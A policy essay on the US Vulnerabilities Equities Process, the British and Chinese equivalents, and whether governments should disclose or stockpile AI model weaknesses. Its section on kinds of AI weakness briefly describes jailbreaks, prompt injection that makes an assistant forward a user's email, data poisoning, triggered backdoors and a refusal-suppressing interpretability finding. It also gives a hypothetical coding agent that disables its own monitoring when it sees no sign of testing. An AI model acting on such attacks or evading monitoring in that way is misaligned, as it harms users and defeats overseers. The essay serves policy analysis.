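# The Vulnerabilities Equities Process as a model for disclosing or stockpiling AI model weaknesses

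## Software flaws, AI model weaknesses and the choice to fix or keep them

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) is the procedure the United States government uses to decide whether to disclose or retain a software flaw that its agencies know about and the software's maker does not. Disclosing the flaw allows the maker to repair it, while retaining it allows spies, police and soldiers to use it to get into other people's computers. An "equity" is an agency's stake in the outcome. For example, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, may want to keep a way into a phone, while a department whose staff use that phone may want the flaw fixed. AI models have weaknesses too, and whether a procedure for software flaws could handle them depends on how closely they resemble those flaws.

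The VEP exists because the same flaw usually sits in an opponent's systems and in one's own. This was rarely a problem in the Second World War. Germany enciphered its messages with the Enigma machine while American forces used a different one, SIGABA, so the Allies could break Enigma without weakening their own systems. *Nobody But Us*, Buchanan's 2017 essay for the Hoover Institution, contrasts that with the present, when governments worldwide run the same operating systems and terrorists use the same models of phone as everyone else. An agency that leaves a flaw in Windows so that it can read a foreign army's files also leaves its own government's computers exposed. It mostly has to choose between using the flaw and fixing it, although it can go on exploiting targets that install updates late or never. This tension is acute for the United States but absent for North Korea, which, as Buchanan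 points out, depends very little on computers.

Suppose a home router's login page checks the password but skips the check whenever someone types a user name longer than the programmer allowed for. That gap is a vulnerability, a weakness that someone can exploit to break a system's security. The few lines of code that send an overlong name and open the router are an exploit. Until the manufacturer learns of the gap, it is called a zero-day, because the defenders have had zero days to prepare, and no patch (a corrective update) exists. A researcher who finds the gap and wants it closed will normally tell the manufacturer in private, allow some time for a patch, and only then publish. This is called coordinated disclosure, and Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for such flaws, allows 90 days for it. An intelligence agency that finds the same gap can also disclose it this way, or it can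 write the exploit and say nothing, which leaves the routers in its own country's homes and town halls open to anyone else who finds the gap.

### Nobody but us

The NSA's way around the dilemma is called NOBUS, for "nobody but us". It is the judgement that only the agency holding a flaw can exploit it. If that is right, the agency can leave the flaw unrepaired at little risk to its own side. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of an encryption weakness that takes "four acres of Cray [super]computers in the basement" to exploit. In his view, the agency had no ethical or legal duty to get such a flaw patched.

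Computing power is one condition that NOBUS assumes. Much internet encryption relies on large prime numbers, and many systems reuse the same ones. Buchanan reports an estimate that several hundred million dollars would buy a machine able to crack one such prime a year, and that a single success would open two-thirds of the world's virtual private networks. Another condition is access, since important cables cross American territory and American companies that hold data from around the world must answer American legal demands. A third is skill, including the ability to find a flaw that an adversary is unlikely to find.

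Some of these advantages last longer than others. An opponent who learns about the reused primes still has to build the computer. An advantage that consists only of knowing about a flaw ends when somebody else finds, buys or steals it, as happened with EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for Windows that leakers published in 2017. The judgement also concerns abilities that rivals hide; nobody outside a foreign intelligence service knows how much supercomputing it has. Buchanan thought in 2017 that the era of NOBUS was already ending, because adversaries had become more capable and strong encryption had become the default.

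### Kinds of AI model weakness

An AI system is a model plus a good deal of ordinary software. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) use "model" to mean only the parameters, the numbers that training produces, in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, the report of an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held with Stanford. The system also includes the sensors, hardware and code around the parameters. That code has ordinary bugs. A memory overflow in the program that runs a model, for example, may let an intruder take over the machine regardless of what the model has learned. The maker can patch the bug like any other software flaw.

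An AI model weakness is a way to make the trained model itself behave against its developer's or user's intent. The behaviour comes from training on data, so there is seldom a line of code to correct. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the official taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates model weaknesses from software flaws in much the same way. It covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of models and leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to traditional cybersecurity.

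Several kinds of weakness can be exploited through a model's inputs. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model misclassifies it. Researchers have made vision models classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give answers its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a user can obtain instructions for a weapon by asking for them as a scene in a novel. In prompt injection, text hidden in material that a model reads makes the model follow a stranger's instructions. A hidden line in a web page might make an assistant summarising the page forward the user's email to the page's author.

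Other weaknesses enter during training. Someone who controls part of the training data can poison it, for instance by labelling junk mail "legitimate" in a spam filter's training data until the filter lets such mail through. A backdoor is a deliberately planted behaviour that only someone who knows the trigger can use. If a classifier is trained on enough images of tanks that have a yellow square on the hull and are labelled "lorry", it will label any tank with the square a lorry and otherwise perform normally. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the attacker must control both the training data and the later input that carries the trigger. At first, only whoever planted the backdoor knows the trigger, so the backdoor meets the NOBUS condition.

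A competitor can also build a working imitation of a hosted model without seeing its parameters, by sending it a great many questions and training a second model on the replies. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field's first ten years, groups this kind of theft with attacks that recover users' face and fingerprint templates from biometric systems.

Two other kinds of knowledge come more from AI safety research than from computer security. An interpretability finding is knowledge of how a model works, gained by examining its parameters and internal activity. For example, a laboratory might learn that one pattern of activity controls a model's refusals and that suppressing it stops them. Evidence of misalignment is evidence that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. An example would be logs of a coding agent that disables its own monitoring whenever it detects no sign that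 it is being tested.

Misalignment fits poorly into security catalogues because it doesn't require an attacker. The NIST taxonomy indexes misaligned outputs under integrity violations, but it classifies attacks, partly by the attacker's goals, and Vassilev and colleagues exclude design flaws that cause failures outside adversarial use. A model with unintended aims of its own seems to fall outside that scope. Still, a government that discovered such aims in a rival's model would have the kind of secret the VEP covers, a fact about someone else's system that its maker may not know.

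It is often unclear what counts as a vulnerability, even among the established kinds. Musser and colleagues give the example of people wearing sunglasses, which makes it harder for a facial recognition system to identify them. This could be considered an attack on the model or just ordinary behavior. An agency would need to know which in order to decide whether to submit such a finding for review, and it can't work that out from the router example.

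### How the question came to AI

The question reached AI in February 2018, when Brundage, Avin and colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by 26 researchers that grew out of a workshop in Oxford. In a short passage headed "Responsible 'AI 0-Day' Disclosure", they asked whether AI researchers should adopt a norm of warning affected parties before publishing a vulnerability, whom to notify, how much notice to give, and what the equivalent of patching is for an AI system. They also raised the possibility that everyone should presume AI systems vulnerable until proven secure, which would make the norm unnecessary.

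One might object on the agencies' behalf that this presumption seems to settle less than it is meant to, since general knowledge cannot replace a particular secret.

 Everybody may know that image classifiers are easy to fool while a single agency knows the pattern that fools one particular targeting system.

Brundage and colleagues had researchers and companies in mind. Four years later, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) asked in *Securing AI*, a CSET policy brief, whether governments that know about such vulnerabilities have an obligation to disclose them. They do not answer that question, but they do show how existing rules would apply. US policy on discovered vulnerabilities refers to "the expectation that [vulnerabilities] will be patched", but vulnerabilities in AI models often are not. Britain does not disclose flaws in software that is unsupported or "vulnerable-by-design", reasoning that fixing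 one flaw in such software brings no security benefit. Many deployed models contain weaknesses that their vendors know about but do not or cannot fix. If officials applied the British reasoning to these models, the exception could cover a large part of the field and leave users unaware of the risk.

Lohn and Hoffman argue that, because a patch may never come, whoever discloses a weakness should inform users and their security staff as well as the vendor, and should concentrate on mitigations such as redundant sensors. They would also share working exploits more readily than is usual for software, so that users can test their own copies. They considered this fairly safe because attacks on AI tended to be unreliable outside the laboratory. For example, a pattern painted on a missile launcher to disguise it fails if a single frame from the wrong angle reveals it. The same unreliability would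 lower the value of an attack that a government kept in reserve. But the argument draws mainly on systems that recognise images and other signals. It applies poorly to chatbots and agents, because jailbreaks and prompt injections are plain text and don't depend on lighting or camera angle.

How much the software precedent helps with a given weakness depends on four facts, the first of which is whether anyone can fix it. A software patch often fixes a flaw by changing a few lines. The developer of an AI model may have to retrain it at great expense, and get only a partial fix that makes the model perform worse. Where no fix exists, disclosure provides less protection, but intelligence agencies also lose less by it because much of the weakness remains exploitable.

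The decision to fix or keep a weakness also depends on who else is likely to find it. Looking for a jailbreak takes little more than access to a chat window. Finding the internal pattern behind a refusal requires the model's parameters, which anyone can download for an open-weight model but the developer of a closed model keeps private. A NOBUS ("nobody but us") judgement might therefore be defensible for one kind of weakness and absurd for another, even within the same model.

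The choice also depends on whose systems share the flaw. A classifier that a rival's army has trained on its own data may have little in common with any model at home, so attacking it may expose no domestic system, just as breaking the German Enigma did not expose the American SIGABA. Commercial models, however, cross borders, and users adapt them. Lohn and Hoffman mention phones whose face recognition adjusts to the owner, so that a deceptive input might unlock one phone and have no effect on another, which makes it hard to say who is at risk.

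Finally, the choice depends on who would receive the report. The router's manufacturer can send out updates. The developer of an open-weight model can release a corrected version but cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. If the weakness is in a rival state's model, the report would go to a company in that state, and perhaps through the company to its government.

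## How the United States, Britain and China decide what to do with a software flaw

The American process goes back to a cybersecurity directive that President George W. Bush signed in January 2008. Officials drew up the first version of the VEP in response to paragraph 49 of the directive and a joint plan for using the government's offensive abilities to defend American systems. It took effect on 16 February 2010, and the government classified even its existence. For three years, most agencies ignored it. In the computer security newsletter Zero Day's article *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, recalls that only the NSA was reviewing the flaws it found, and that its reviews did not reach the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for security policy.

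The public learned of the process because of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library that websites use to protect their traffic. Researchers announced the flaw in April 2014, two years after it entered the code. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about it for most of that time and exploited it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied this. To support the denial, it revealed that the government had a formal procedure for such cases, which was "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, then sued under the Freedom of Information Act and in 2016 obtained a redacted copy of the procedure's 2010 text.

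On 15 November 2017, the White House published a rewritten charter, the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, with only one annex classified. It assigned coordination to the NSC staff so that no single agency would lead the process. The 2010 text had emphasised the government's own interests, according to Zero Day, but the new one puts the public's interest in cybersecurity first and allows secrecy only for a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The charter is a policy, not a law, and although Congress later required reports to its intelligence committees, an administration can change everything else as long as it notifies those committees.

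### Who decides in Washington

Ten departments and agencies send representatives to the Equities Review Board (ERB), which meets monthly, or sooner if a case is urgent. They are the departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, the Treasury, Energy and Commerce, along with the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the Office of Management and Budget. The Defense Department's delegation includes the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defence command. The Justice Department's includes the FBI, and Homeland Security's includes the Secret Service and the department's centre for responding to cyberattacks. Another agency can join for a particular flaw if it shows that it has a stake in it. Companies and members of the public have no seat.

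Some agencies send people from both sides of the argument. The NSA sends staff who collect foreign signals and staff who protect American systems. It also serves as the board's secretariat, which circulates submissions, writes the annual report and keeps the records. These must show at least who submitted a flaw, what the board decided and when, and whether the decision is due for reassessment. The charter requires the secretariat to be neutral and independent, although it works under the authority of the Secretary of Defense and the NSA has strong reasons to retain flaws. The president's cybersecurity coordinator, or an equivalent successor, directs the process and may give the secretariat's job to another agency if that agency's head agrees.

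### One flaw through the calendar

Suppose an NSA team discovers that a popular home router lets in anyone who types an overlong user name. Agencies must submit a flaw to the process if it is both "newly discovered and not publicly known". The charter defines "newly discovered" as anything the government has found since 16 February 2010, when the first version took effect, though agencies may submit older finds too. A flaw counts as publicly known if information about it is in the public domain or if the manufacturer knows about it, even if the manufacturer has told nobody and repaired nothing. This manufacturer doesn't know about the router flaw, so the NSA must submit it. The same rule would apply if the flaw were in open-source software, a power station's control system or a program the government had written for itself.

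The NSA submits the flaw on Monday 2 March. It describes the flaw, lists the affected models and recommends retaining it, because a foreign ministry the agency monitors uses these routers in its embassies. The charter calls for submission "as soon as is practicable" but sets no fixed deadline, so the team could already have known about the flaw for some time.

The secretariat acknowledges the submission the same day and has one business day, until Tuesday 3 March, to notify every member agency. Agencies that claim an equity then have five business days, until 10 March, to accept or oppose the recommendation. The CIA accepts it. Homeland Security and Commerce oppose it because American shops sell the router and many town halls use it. The NSA's specialists then have seven business days, until 19 March, to talk to the objectors and the secretariat and try to reach an agreement. The board would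 simply ratify any agreement, but the talks fail, so the participants draw up options for the board's meeting on 25 March.

The board tries to reach a consensus and, if it can't, votes. The charter doesn't specify the majority needed or set a deadline, and states only that the board should decide "in a timely fashion". If the vote favours disclosure, this is still a preliminary determination, and the NSA has five business days, until 1 April, to contest it. An appeal would go through the NSC's committees, with no deadline, and nobody would tell the manufacturer until it ended. Nothing in the charter would oblige the NSA to stop using the flaw in the meantime, so an agency can gain time by appealing even if it eventually loses.

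If the NSA does not contest the vote, the manufacturer should learn of the flaw within seven business days "when possible", so by 10 April, 39 days after the submission. The agency that submitted the flaw normally notifies the manufacturer, because the charter presumes that it knows the flaw best, but it can ask another agency to do so. It must also check how the manufacturer responds. If the manufacturer refuses to repair the router or takes too long given the danger, the government may take other steps to protect users.

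If the board voted to retain the router flaw, it would reconsider that decision once a year until the government disclosed the flaw, somebody else made it public or some other measure removed the danger. If an agency saw criminals or a foreign service exploiting the flaw between reviews, it would have to report this at once, and the board would have to reopen the discussion by the next business day. Agencies can defend their own networks, or warn somebody who is under attack, without waiting for the board.

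### What the board weighs

Annex B of the charter lists questions that members should consider, about both the present and the near future. The longest of its four parts deals with defence. Members ask how widely people use the product, how much they rely on its security, what access an attacker would need and how much damage the flaw could do. They also ask how likely other attackers are to discover it, and a NOBUS judgement depends on the answer. For the router, most of the answers favour disclosure. The device is in millions of homes, an attacker needs only to reach the login page, and overlong inputs are among the first things any researcher would test.

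The questions about patching are less one-sided. Attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the patched version, then attack everyone who has not updated. Annex B's questions therefore include whether enough users will install the patch "to offset the harm to security caused by educating attackers", and what share of systems will stay unpatched for more than a year or for ever. Owners of home routers seldom update them, so publishing a router flaw could harm more people than it protects, at least for a while, unless the manufacturer can install the patch remotely. Under the charter, the case for disclosing a flaw is thus weaker if the flaw is hard to repair in practice, however dangerous it is.

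In the second part, members consider what the flaw is worth to spies, soldiers and police. They ask what it has already produced, what it might produce, and whether it helps against hackers, important intelligence or military targets, or threats to troops and civilians. If the NSA could read the embassies' traffic another way, the case for keeping the flaw would be weaker. But disclosure might show the target how the agency had been getting in, which is a reason to keep the flaw secret.

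The commercial and diplomatic parts each contain one question, about how the government's relations with industry or with other countries would be affected if its knowledge of the flaw came out. Both concern embarrassment to the government. No question specifically covers harm that the flaw might do to, say, an ally's hospitals, though members may raise matters that are not on the list. The charter also calls for repeatable methods that allow members to assess benefits and risks objectively, "to the extent possible and practical". It assigns no weight to any answer, so two boards could answer every question about the router identically and still decide differently.

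### Halfway measures and exemptions

The board has options besides telling the manufacturer or telling nobody. It could advise town halls to switch off remote administration of their routers without explaining why. It could let the NSA use the flaw only against the embassies, or brief American and allied officials at a classified level. It could also have the manufacturer informed by "indirect means", a phrase that, as Zero Day points out, the charter does not explain. An anonymous tip or a message through a friendly researcher would presumably count. Advice and briefings reduce the risk to the people who receive them, but leave ordinary owners of the router exposed.

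Some flaws never come before the board. The charter exempts certain vulnerabilities covered by agreements with partners or connected with sensitive operations, with details in the classified annex. The agency that holds an exempt flaw keeps its own list and reports directly to the board's chair, while the other members learn only how many such flaws each agency has. According to Zero Day, the exemption covers flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement or receives from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. A seller asks for a non-disclosure agreement when he wants to sell the same flaw to other customers. Other people may well hold those flaws, so a NOBUS judgement would be weakest in cases the board cannot examine.

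Agencies also bypass the board for flaws that they find through security research or while responding to an attack and that they mean to disclose quickly. This exemption is harmless, since the manufacturer gets the report anyway. Under a special rule for encryption, if somebody finds a flaw in a cryptographic function that the NSA has approved, or in government-built equipment that it has certified, the NSA takes over responsibility for the flaw and for submitting it to the process.

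The charter also keeps four kinds of discovery out of the evaluation altogether:

- a poor configuration that trades security for convenience or reliability, such as a router whose owner has left the factory password in place so that every technician can get in
- the misuse of a feature that the device really has, for example turning on a conference phone's automatic answering to listen to a room
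- the misuse of engineering and configuration tools, as when an intruder uses the maker's own programming software to change the settings of a pump
- the finding that a device has no security features by design, as with an old factory controller that obeys any command it receives

An agency can use any of these for years without having to justify its silence to the board. The exclusions make some sense, because a manufacturer cannot patch a customer's bad password and already knows if it built a controller without security protections. But the second exclusion is broad, since much hacking, and much abuse of AI models, consists of making a legitimate feature do something its designers did not expect.

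### Britain's equities process

In Britain, the debate over whether to disclose a flaw takes place largely within GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which protects British networks, is part of GCHQ. The two bodies jointly published GCHQ's procedure for the first time in November 2018 and said that they do not disclose every vulnerability they find (GCHQ, 2018).

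In Britain, a technical panel of experts from across the intelligence agencies makes the first assessment. The case then goes to an Equity Board, to which other departments send representatives "as required". The board's chair is a senior civil servant, usually from the NCSC, who answers to the NCSC's chief executive. The chief executive also heads the oversight committee that takes the cases the board passes up. The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* describes this structure; it comes from IPCO, the office of the commissioner who oversees the use of surveillance powers in Britain. In exceptional cases, the chief executive can send a decision on to the director of GCHQ and the Foreign Secretary, under a provision that SecurityWeek quotes. The British process therefore gives a central role to the head of the NCSC, a defensive body, while the American one relies on a vote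 among departments. But the head of the NCSC also works for GCHQ, which has its own uses for the flaws.

GCHQ's criteria, which Tech Monitor reproduced when they came out, resemble those in Annex B. Officials consider whether anyone can remedy the flaw, what intelligence it would yield and what might happen to government, industry and the public if it stayed open. They must also consider how much they depend on that particular flaw and whether disclosing it would damage other operations or those of partners. GCHQ discloses flaws by default and may retain one only if there is "a clear and overriding national security benefit". Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, gave a second reason for silence, which is that disclosure could make a product's users less secure. This is also the concern behind the American questions about patching. As in Washington, a decision to retain is not permanent.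 ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* reports that officials review every decision within twelve months, or sooner if they get new evidence.

The British process differs most clearly from the American one in that an outsider can inspect it. IPCO's *The Equities Process* explains that the Investigatory Powers Commissioner first took on this role at the request of GCHQ's director, without a basis in statute. Inspectors visited twice in 2019 and observed a meeting of the Equity Board. They saw evidence that GCHQ made careful decisions about individual vulnerabilities, but questioned how far it was assessing the combined risk of its decisions over time. IPCO recommended that GCHQ consider how ministers could oversee the process better, and expected a first annual report to the Foreign Secretary.

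The point about combined risk also applies to the United States, because Annex B considers one vulnerability at a time. A government could justify keeping each of a hundred flaws while the hundred together left its hospitals and ministries badly exposed. A theft or leak could also release many of them at once, a risk that assessing each flaw separately would miss.

The inspections have had a legal basis since 8 December 2022. The Home Office's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner (Oversight Functions) Regulations 2022* require the Commissioner to keep GCHQ's process under review, with powers to audit, inspect and investigate. Limited funding may restrict this oversight. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists oversight of the process among the duties the Commissioner has taken on without additional funding. IPCO's budget for 2025/26 was £15.31 million,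 about 4% less than the year before, and the office warned that further cuts could lead to fewer or less thorough inspections.

The American charter provides for no such inspector, although Congress receives reports. Unlike the British procedure, it gives trade and finance departments a permanent seat. In *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group, welcomed the publication but objected that the decision-makers come almost entirely from the intelligence community.

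### China's 48-hour rule

China, by contrast, requires a company that learns of a flaw in its network product to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) within 48 hours. MIIT, the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security published the rules in July 2021, and they took effect that September. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers, still gives the deadline as current law. Manufacturers must also keep a channel open for outside reports, log what they receive for at least six months, and verify and repair the flaws, according to a summary by Han Kun Law Offices, a Chinese law firm.

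China also restricts researchers. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a report for the Atlantic Council, explains that they may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and MIIT. They also may not exaggerate how serious a flaw is or release code that demonstrates an attack. They may not give details to organisations abroad other than the manufacturer, a ban noted in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026). The duty to report apparently extends to flaws in other companies' products. In December 2021, Chinese regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because it had failed to report a flaw in Log4j, an open-source logging tool used in programs worldwide (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023).

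Suppose a researcher in Shenzhen finds the gap in the router and tells the manufacturer. The manufacturer starts work on a patch and files its report within two days, so the state learns of the flaw before anyone has repaired it. In the United States that flaw would not be eligible for the VEP, because the manufacturer's awareness makes it "publicly known". The VEP deals with flaws that the government has found and the manufacturer has not, while the Chinese rules require manufacturers to report the flaws they know about.

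Such a report is most useful to a hacking unit before the patch arrives. Cary and Del Rosso cite an average wait of nine days for 2018 and 2019, based on data from the security company Mandiant. That figure comes from flaws registered in the American system, however, and nobody outside China knows how quickly Chinese companies patch. The period lasts longer when users update late. The state may also know about some flaws that the manufacturer doesn't. For instance, researchers funded by MIIT look for weaknesses in internet-connected cars, including foreign makes, and must report them to the ministry's database, but they need not tell the manufacturer.

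### Whether the reports feed state hacking

Article 7 of the rules requires MIIT to share the reports it receives with the Ministry of Public Security and with CNCERT/CC, China's national team for responding to computer emergencies. CNCERT/CC runs a vulnerability database whose partner organisations can see incoming reports. Cary and Del Rosso found that these partners include the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), the civilian intelligence service. Another is Beijing Topsec, a contractor for the Chinese military that investigators have linked to the hacking of the American insurer Anthem. In an interview with The Record, a cybersecurity news site, Cary compared this to making American companies report every flaw to the civilian cybersecurity agency, and then telling the CIA and the NSA to join its database as partners.

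The MSS also has a supply of vulnerabilities that does not depend on the 2021 rules. It runs its own database, and the private companies that support it have to deliver a set number of vulnerabilities each year. There were 15 such companies in 2016 and 151 in 2023. From the membership requirements, Cary and Del Rosso calculate that the companies must together employ at least 1,190 researchers and hand over at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. These are the minimums that the contracts imply, and the database's public entries do not show how many flaws the companies actually deliver. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future compared publication dates and concluded that the MSS had probably delayed publishing serious flaws in this database while its hackers used them.

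So the intelligence service has access to the reports and a history of exploiting similar ones. The evidence that the 2021 rules have led to more hacking is weaker. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state groups were using more zero-days and called this a "likely" result of the rules, but Cary and Del Rosso concede that Microsoft had less than a year of data. Hackers might have had more zero-days even without the rules, because China had barred its researchers from foreign hacking contests in 2017 and the MSS was recruiting more suppliers throughout those years.

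Cary and Del Rosso's own statistical evidence comes from industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and utilities. CNCERT/CC published a few hundred flaws in such systems in its database each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. If MIIT were passing the reports to manufacturers, a rule against publishing before a patch exists would only delay the entries, which would appear once the patches came out. The two researchers saw no sign of this and infer that manufacturers are not receiving the reports. One foreign company told them that it was submitting its own flaws to the Chinese database, had received no reports from others in return, and was getting far fewer reports from China than before. The inference assumes that researchers kept finding and reporting industrial flaws at the old rate. If the new rules discouraged them from looking, the figures would fall even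 if nobody was withholding reports.

Insurance Journal (2025) reports that in leaked chat records, employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, discussed a request to the Ministry of Public Security for zero-days discovered at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, an Atlantic Council fellow who studied the logs, called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. American prosecutors have charged several i-Soon employees with carrying out attacks for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. The records concern a contest rather than the mandatory reports, but they suggest that state hackers believe they can request flaws found by Chinese researchers.

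The Chinese foreign ministry defends the reporting rules as a way to prevent leaks of information about vulnerabilities, and a defensive purpose is plausible. The Strategist's *China's vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first* argued in 2021 that the rules leave room for opportunistic offensive use, but that this is not their only aim. Cary and Del Rosso acknowledge that security companies with access to the reports could learn to detect an attack before any patch exists, which would be an advantage over the American system, though they could not confirm that companies get such access. The rules probably serve both purposes, and the same report can go to a defender and a hacker on the same day. Cary and Del Rosso's account of the Chinese system includes no board where somebody must argue that the state should give up a flaw.

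AI has since given China a possible reason to tighten the rules. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large American companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws. Chinese companies could not get access, so Beijing might have published less about weaknesses in Chinese products to avoid helping foreigners with better tools. Mosk checked for this because he used Chinese companies as the comparison group for measuring the model's effect, and a simultaneous change in Chinese policy would have made the comparison unreliable.

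Mosk found no sign of a change. Nobody had amended the 2021 rules, and the number of published flaws in Chinese products rose from about 157 a month in the six months before the launch to 193 in the six months after it. Chinese manufacturers issued identifiers for 62 a month, up from 46. The share registered by bodies outside the manufacturers' control should have grown if Chinese companies had started disclosing less, but it went from 63% to 61%. More independent researchers received credit for finding flaws in Chinese products, and a stricter policy should have discouraged them. Flaws in Chinese products did take longer to appear after registration, a median of 8.1 days compared with 1.6, but the figure for 2024 was 7.9, and he considers these timings weak evidence.

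Mosk acknowledges that his test, like any based on public data, cannot detect flaws that the authorities kept out of every public database. In 2024 about 33 flaws a month appeared only in a Chinese national database, but such entries had almost stopped by September 2025, before the launch, so they could not show any later restriction. Because he counted flaws in Chinese products, his figures also cannot show what happens to flaws that Chinese researchers find in American products, which would interest a Chinese intelligence service more.

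## What the US process has disclosed, and what its critics say

Public data also show very little about the flaws the American government keeps. For years, officials claimed that it discloses more than 90% of the flaws that go through the VEP but, as Zero Day points out, they never gave the number of flaws behind the percentage. Schwartz and Knake (2016), in *Government's Role in Vulnerability Disclosure*, quote a larger claim from a 2014 speech by Admiral Michael Rogers, then head of the NSA: "by orders of magnitude, the greatest number of vulnerabilities we find, we share". Taken literally, that means the NSA shares at least a hundred flaws for every one it keeps, whereas a 90% disclosure rate means nine for every one.

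### A single page for fiscal 2023

The only yearly figures come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, which Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon published as the Biden administration was ending. In the year to September 2023, the government disclosed 39 flaws to vendors or the public through the VEP. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 had been retained by the board in an earlier year. The office could not report how many of the 39 had since been patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

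If the 39 disclosed flaws were 90% of those the board reviewed, it retained only about 4 of roughly 43. But this estimate uses a percentage that officials gave without naming a year, and it depends on what counts as a review, since the board reconsiders every retained flaw annually. Suppose the board began the year with 60 retained flaws and disclosed 10 of them, then received 32 new ones and disclosed 29. It would have disclosed 91% of the new submissions but only 42% of all the flaws it considered (39 of 92). The government would end the year holding 53 flaws, and the appendix would contain the same figures it does now.

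The 53 would still leave out flaws that never reach the board, such as those an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement. The 39, however, leave out flaws that agencies report quickly without a review, so the government may be disclosing more than the appendix suggests. Britain's GCHQ said in April 2016 that it had disclosed 20 flaws in three months, a pace of 80 a year. This is about twice the American figure, but the two agencies may not count the same things.

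A count also gives every flaw the same weight. The board could disclose 39 minor flaws, withhold four that could be used to hack most of the world's phones, and still report a disclosure rate above 90%.

The ten older flaws are the most informative part of the appendix. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and used to advise the government's now-disbanded Cyber Safety Review Board, told Zero Day that each time one of these flaws came up for review before 2023, the VEP's review board must have decided that the risk had not grown enough to give it up. Nobody outside the government knows what changed. If criminals or a foreign service had started using the flaws, the number would help researchers estimate how often others rediscover flaws the government is hiding. But an agency may instead have finished an operation or found another way in.

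The missing patch figure is odd because the U.S. Government charter requires the agency that discloses a flaw to check how the manufacturer responds, so that agency should know the outcome in each case. But the charter doesn't require the secretariat to record the outcome, and the information may never leave the agency. Without it, the board can't check its past predictions about whether a manufacturer would release a patch.

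### What the government must report

Congress wrote the reporting duty into law in December 2019, as section 3316a of title 50 of the U.S. Code. At least once a year, the Director of National Intelligence must send the congressional intelligence committees a classified report on the previous year. The report must include the number of flaws submitted to the VEP, the number disclosed to each vendor or to the public, and the number excluded from review, by category. The committees can subtract disclosures from submissions to find how many of the year's submitted flaws the government kept. But the law does not require the report to include the number of flaws still held from earlier years, or how long the government has held them.

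The report must include an unclassified appendix giving the number of flaws disclosed and the number known to have been patched. An amendment of March 2022 also requires the director to publish this appendix. According to Zero Day, appendices should exist going back to 2018, but the one for 2023 was the first to be published. ODNI does not appear to have published any for fiscal 2024 or 2025.

The director may lawfully skip a year's report by notifying the committees in writing that Congress has already received the VEP secretariat's own annual report and that it contains the same information. The duty to publish applies only to appendices submitted with the director's report, so on a literal reading the director need not publish anything for a skipped year. It is unclear whether this explains any of the missing years.

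Apart from these reports, the VEP is only a policy, which a president can rewrite or end. An intelligence agency that significantly changes how it decides which flaws to submit must tell the committees, but it can wait until 30 days after the change. This requirement doesn't seem to cover changes in how the board votes or what it weighs. A president who wanted to retain more flaws might not need to change the policy, since the board's members represent agency heads who answer to him. The members could instead find an "overriding interest" in secrecy more often.

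### Criticisms and replies

The process lapsed once, between 2010 and 2013. In December 2013, a group that President Obama had asked to review American surveillance recommended that the NSC staff manage a review of zero-days. Its report did not mention that such a process had existed on paper for almost four years. Michael Daniel, Obama's cybersecurity adviser, later said in the agencies' defence that they "probably were disclosing" flaws by default in those years and had mainly failed to keep one another informed. No published figures for the period can confirm this. Schwartz and Knake, who both worked on cybersecurity for the NSC, thought the revived process was working well by 2016 but found the lapse troubling, because little in the rules would prevent another. They wanted an executive order that would bind every agency.

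They also wanted to stop agencies from buying flaws under non-disclosure agreements. A seller who keeps the right to resell a flaw can sell it to an adversary, and the American government may be unable to warn anyone. They proposed that the government buy only exclusive rights, including the right to disclose. The likely objection is that exclusive rights cost more and some sellers would refuse, so agencies would lose access to flaws that other buyers would still get. That loss matters to an agency that needs to get into a particular phone, but it is a weak argument for exempting these flaws from review, since the board could at least weigh the danger of a flaw it had no right to disclose.

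The NSA's role as record keeper seemed easier to defend in 2010 than it does now. The secretariat then belonged to the Information Assurance Directorate, the part of the NSA that protected American systems, which Schwartz and Knake call a strong voice for cybersecurity. In 2016 the NSA decided to merge that directorate with the one that collects foreign signals. Schwartz and Knake proposed moving the secretariat to the Department of Homeland Security to avoid even the appearance of a conflict. In the 2017 charter, the White House left the secretariat at the NSA and added a requirement that it be neutral. The secretariat has no vote of its own, which limits the harm it could do, but anyone reviewing the process would have to rely on its records.

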